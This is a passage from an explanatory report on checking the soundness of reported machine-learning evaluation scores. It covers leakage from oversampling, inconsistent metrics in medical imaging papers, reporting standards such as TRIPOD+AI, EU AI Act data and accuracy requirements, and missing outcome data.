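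Fazekas and Kovács applied this check to one of the eleven preterm-birth studies that Vandewiele and colleagues had rebuilt. That study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. The original data have 38 preterm and 262 term pregnancies, which can be divided among five folds in 918 ways, none of which could produce these scores. The study mentioned oversampling the preterm cases to 244 but didn't make clear whether the synthetic cases were also in the test folds. With 244 positives, the program found an arrangement that could produce the reported scores.

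That arrangement puts one positive case in one fold and 100 in another, which is bizarre, so it shows only that the scores are possible. A simpler and more informative check is to calculate prevalence from accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, which gives 48%. Preterm births make up 13% of the original recordings, but 48% (244 of 506) once synthetic patients are added. This calculation is only approximate for scores averaged over folds, but the match is strong evidence that the study tested its model on synthetic patients. Vandewiele and colleagues had to rebuild the model to reach the same conclusion.

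The test has also exposed disagreements about which cases to count. Researchers who trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina label each pixel as vessel or background. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the round area the camera captures, so they are very easy to classify. Some papers count them and others don't, usually without saying so. In 100 papers, Fazekas and Kovács found that about 30% of the scores matched neither way of counting. The rest matched only one, and most of the papers had ranked methods by figures that weren't comparable.

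They also looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that could be typing errors. The other two had more serious problems. One gave accuracies higher than both sensitivity and specificity, and the other averaged its scores over both classes in a way that made "sensitivity" equal to accuracy.

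Passing this test is only weak evidence that the scores are sound, though failing it is conclusive. Perfect scores are possible with any number of cases, so the results inflated by data leakage on Edge-IIoTset would pass. Scores rounded to two decimals on a large test set will usually pass too, because many pairs of counts fit them.

### What reporting standards ask for

Outsiders can check much more if researchers describe what they did. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", a form in which researchers have to argue three points: that the test data did not influence training at any step, that each column is a legitimate input to the model, and that the test set represents the cases the paper makes claims about. The last point also covers omitted cases. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than real diagnosis.

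Kapoor and Narayanan say that the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four faulty civil-war papers. This is plausible but untested, because they already knew the errors. They acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may reassure reviewers, and that both authors and reviewers need some expertise. For example, researchers who don't know that rfImpute uses the outcome could sincerely write that their imputation had no leakage.

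Medical researchers have a more established standard in TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for papers on prediction models. Under it, they should explain how they handled missing data, name every performance measure they used and justify each choice. If they corrected for class imbalance, they should say why and how. They should also say whether they then recalibrated the model or its predictions, because rebalancing distorts predicted probabilities.

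TRIPOD+AI concerns reporting, so a paper that openly describes using SMOTE before the split could satisfy it. PROBAST+AI, which replaced an earlier tool in 2025, is for judging whether the methods were sound. Reviewers, editors and health organisations can use it on studies with any kind of model to assess their quality, their risk of bias and whether their results apply to the organisations' own patients.

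### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, safety components of critical infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires that the data used to train, validate and test a system suit its intended purpose, represent the relevant cases well enough and be, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The official summary on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* page omits the qualifier and states that the data must be free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

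Completeness is a poor test by itself. The Pima diabetes file has no empty cells, and median imputation makes any numeric column look complete. The duty to identify gaps is more useful, provided developers look for placeholders as well as blanks. Article 10 doesn't mention class balance by name, but a test set in which half the patients deteriorate is hardly representative of a ward where 3% do. The requirement that data be representative also applies to training data, and it's unclear how regulators will treat a training set that a developer has rebalanced.

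Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to declare that level and the relevant metrics (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). It doesn't prescribe any metric or require a comparison with the majority baseline. A supplier could therefore declare 97% accuracy for an alert that misses most of the patients it should flag, and a regulator would have to argue that the level is not appropriate or the metric not relevant. The article leaves the technical details to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is to encourage.

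As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older alert without ever having to comply with either article.

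Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was finished and the rest were still in development.

### What stored data cannot show

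All the checks in the table depend on the outcome records being correct and complete. Suppose another 100 patients moved from the invented hospital to a different one, and nobody knows whether they deteriorated. Model A flagged 20 of them. At best, only those 20 deteriorated, and sensitivity is 62.5% (200 of 320). At worst, only the other 80 deteriorated, and sensitivity is 47% (180 of 380). Accuracy stays between 93.0% and 94.0%, so it hardly reflects the uncertainty from the missing outcomes.

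*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) found such best and worst cases too far apart to be useful when 10% to 30% of outcomes were missing. It instead estimates each missing outcome's probability, draws plausible outcomes at random many times and reports the resulting spread of scores. In the paper's experiments, the spread was generally about right. But the probabilities are estimated from cases with known outcomes, so they will be too low if the hospital transferred these patients because they were getting worse in ways the table doesn't record. This error can't be detected from the stored data.

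Old records can't show how doctors will order tests next year, or what a cell contained before a clerk overwrote it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a common recommendation for systems already headed for real use, which is to try the model on a small scale first. A hospital can run an alert silently on new patients, so that the model receives only the data available in the system at that moment. This would expose a column that the hospital fills in only after the patient deteriorates.

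A silent trial can't show whether nurses would respond to the alarms or whether patients would benefit. Once staff see the alarms, the records become harder to interpret. If a nurse acts on a correct alarm and the patient recovers on the ward, the hospital records no deterioration, so the alarm counts as false. Measuring the benefit requires comparing patients whose staff see the alarms with similar patients whose staff do not, ideally in a randomised trial.
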